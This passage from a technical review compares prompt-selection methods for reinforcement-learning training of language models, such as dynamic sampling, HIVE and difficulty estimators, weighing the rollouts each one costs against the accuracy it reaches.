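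| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.6 (6.3) | 52.0 (6.3) | 58.6 (6.3) | 59.7 (3.9) | 57.8 (13.1) |

HIVE used 38 to 70 percent fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling and was about as accurate. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it cut total training time from 198 to 86 hours. HIVE's lead in accuracy for that model is doubtful because it comes mostly from MATH500, where HIVE scored 93.0 and dynamic sampling 82.9. The two methods are close on the other benchmarks. When Wu and colleagues trained the same model on a different dataset, the methods they compared scored between 82.3 and 82.8 on MATH500. If 93.0 is a misprint for 83.0, HIVE's average is 58.1, almost the same as dynamic sampling's.

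The fixed filter scored 1.2 to 9.4 points lower than GRESO on every model, with the same number of rollouts. Updating alone can't explain this gap, because PCL also updates during training and finished within 0.7 points of the fixed filter on three of the five models. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that stale selections do harm. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint on the test benchmarks, so small differences mean little.

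Zhao and colleagues predict a question's difficulty from its text. They train BERT, a small language model, to predict the policy's pass rate on each question, using the rollouts that GRPO already generates. For the first 100 steps, they train BERT without using its predictions to select prompts. After that, the program generates rollouts only for prompts with predicted pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8.

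Two choices in the estimator's training help it recognize prompts with very high or very low pass rates. The first is to use cross-entropy loss instead of the usual squared error. If p̂ is the predicted pass rate and p the observed one, squared error corrects the estimator's raw output in proportion to (p̂ − p)·p̂(1 − p̂), while cross-entropy corrects it in proportion to p̂ − p. For a prediction of 0.99 and an observed pass rate of 0.5, these values are 0.0049 and 0.49, so squared error corrects a confident mistake more slowly. The second choice is to add a term that penalizes the estimator when it fails to rate a harder prompt as harder by a set margin. Without this term, the predictions could cluster around the dataset's average, and the filter would have little basis for removing anything.

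### Sampling until every group is mixed

DAPO's dynamic sampling selects prompts only after the policy has attempted them, so it never relies on an old label. But if a share u of groups is unanimous, the program has to generate an average of 1/(1 − u) groups for each one it uses, which is two when half are unanimous and five when 80 percent are. The program therefore has to generate more groups as the policy masters its training set.

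In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, generating rollouts took 192 seconds per step with DAPO and 104 with GRPO. This ratio would result if about 46 percent of prompts had rollouts that all received the same reward. The next table compares how often the selection is updated, using the same model and dataset.

| Method | When the selection changes | Average accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Never | 37.9 | 528 |
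| Polaris | At each stage | 38.7 | 584 |
| GRPO with the estimator | Before each batch | 39.4 | 530 |
| DAPO | After generating each batch | 39.8 | 905 |
| DAPO with the estimator instead of dynamic sampling | Before each batch | 40.3 | 530 |

The two DAPO rows give the cleanest comparison because DAPO also changes other parts of GRPO. Replacing dynamic sampling with the estimator cut GPU hours by 41 percent without a measurable loss in accuracy. Accuracy rose by half a point, but almost all of that gain came from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Both versions averaged 39.9 on the other four benchmarks.

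These savings depend on the data. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the estimator outperformed GRPO by 0.3 points on the dataset from the first experiment, 0.8 on an easier dataset and 1.5 on a harder one. The first dataset had the fewest prompts for the filter to remove.

Dynamic sampling, which trains only on groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses, doesn't always improve accuracy. Deng and colleagues tried it on their agent and saw no improvement, so they kept standard GRPO with their filtered data.

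Some methods, such as the scoring part of Learning-Zone Energy, select prompts after generation but don't replace the ones they leave out. This saves little time when generation takes up most of the run. In the 32-billion-parameter run by He and colleagues, generation took 72 percent of the time and policy updates took 9 percent, so skipping 60 percent of the update work would have saved about 5 percent of the total.

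### How updating can go wrong

Updating the selection based on a single group of answers often removes useful prompts. With groups of 16, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 produces both correct and incorrect answers 81 percent of the time. But if the program permanently removes a prompt the first time all 16 answers are correct, this prompt has a 93 percent chance of being removed within 13 visits.

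**Shrinking batches.** If the program drops unanimous groups without replacing them, the batch size varies. He and colleagues leave these groups out because they could still affect the policy through an entropy bonus, which encourages varied answers. Their program averages the loss over the remaining tokens, so each remaining group counts for more. The random error in the average gradient grows by about 40 percent when half the groups drop out, and roughly triples when 90 percent do. Replacing the groups avoids this but requires generating extra answers, as in dynamic sampling.

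A method that selects too few prompts can repeat them too often. If each step uses 256 prompts, a prompt comes up about every 39 steps when 10,000 are active, but about every four steps when only 1,000 are. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy peaked when their filter discarded about 41 percent of prompts and fell when it discarded more.

Wu and colleagues tested HIVE's last step by replacing the entropy of the question with surface features such as its length or the density of math symbols. Average accuracy fell from 48.8 to between 43.6 and 45.1, below the 48.1 that GRESO reached without any such step. The drop may reflect the same problem. A question's length never changes, so ranking by length would favor the same prompts throughout training.

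A predictor's mistakes can also go uncorrected. The estimator that Zhao and colleagues use learns only from prompts that the policy attempts. If it wrongly rates a prompt as impossible, the prompt is skipped, so there are no rollouts to correct the rating directly. The prompt can be selected only if training on other prompts changes its rating.

The remedy is to keep testing some of the excluded prompts. Cui and colleagues do this in the pruning part of Learning-Zone Energy. The method retires a prompt after the policy answers it correctly every time in two consecutive passes over the data. At the start of each pass, it retests a random share of the retired prompts and returns any with a wrong answer to training. Prompts that the policy always fails stay active, so it has a chance to begin solving them. Cui and colleagues estimate that scoring and pruning together reduce training compute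 by 36 percent.

Testing a larger share of retired prompts on each pass finds forgotten ones sooner but takes more rollouts. Suppose 4,000 prompts have retired and each test takes 16 rollouts. Testing a tenth of them takes 6,400 rollouts per pass instead of the 64,000 needed to test them all, but it takes an average of ten passes to reach a prompt that the policy has forgotten. Testing half takes 32,000 rollouts and shortens the average to two passes. HIVE similarly sets a minimum of 0.01 for its history score, so even a prompt with a long run of unanimous groups has a small chance of another attempt.

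### When each schedule is cheapest

The example of 10,000 prompts can show how often to label. Suppose half the groups from the full pool are unanimous, and the program replaces every unanimous group. Right after labeling, the selected prompts give only mixed groups. The share of unanimous groups then rises steadily, and it would reach half by the end of the run if the prompts were filtered only once.

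| Times the developer labels the pool | Rollouts for labels | Rollouts for training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.10 million | 4.10 million |
| 1 | 0.16 million | 2.84 million | 3.00 million |
| 2 | 0.32 million | 2.36 million | 2.68 million |
| 4 | 0.64 million | 2.19 million | 2.83 million |
| 10 | 1.60 million | 2.10 million | 3.70 million |

The first labeling saves over a million rollouts, the second saves about 320,000, and frequent labeling wastes more than it saves. A formula gives the best number approximately. Let R be the number of rollouts the run trains on, L the number needed to label the pool once, and U the unanimous share that a single filter would reach by the end. If the developer labels s times at equal intervals, the average unanimous share is about U/(2s), so labels and replacements together take about

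s·L + R·U/(2s)

rollouts. This is smallest when s = √(R·U/(2L)), which is 1.8 in the example.

A single pass uses the least compute when labels go out of date slowly. If the unanimous share reached only 15 percent by the end of the run, the formula would give one pass. A single pass also works well for labels that mark broken tasks, since these stay the same, and for labels that several developers can share.

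**Staged passes** are most compute-efficient in a long run over a small pool. With ten times as many steps and the same final share, the formula gives about 6. Later passes can also take fewer rollouts than the table assumes, because training already measures the selected prompts and only the discarded half needs new labels. In the 500-step example, labeling either two or four times would then take about 2.6 million rollouts in total.

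Continuous selection takes the fewest rollouts when the pool is so large that the policy sees most prompts only once or twice. Labeling 100,000 prompts takes 1.6 million rollouts, which brings the total for filtering once to 4.4 million, compared with 4.1 million for replacement alone. A good predictor makes continuous selection more attractive for smaller pools too. If it avoided half of the unanimous groups without rejecting any useful prompts, the run would take 3.1 million rollouts without labeling any prompts, about as many as filtering the 10,000 prompts once.
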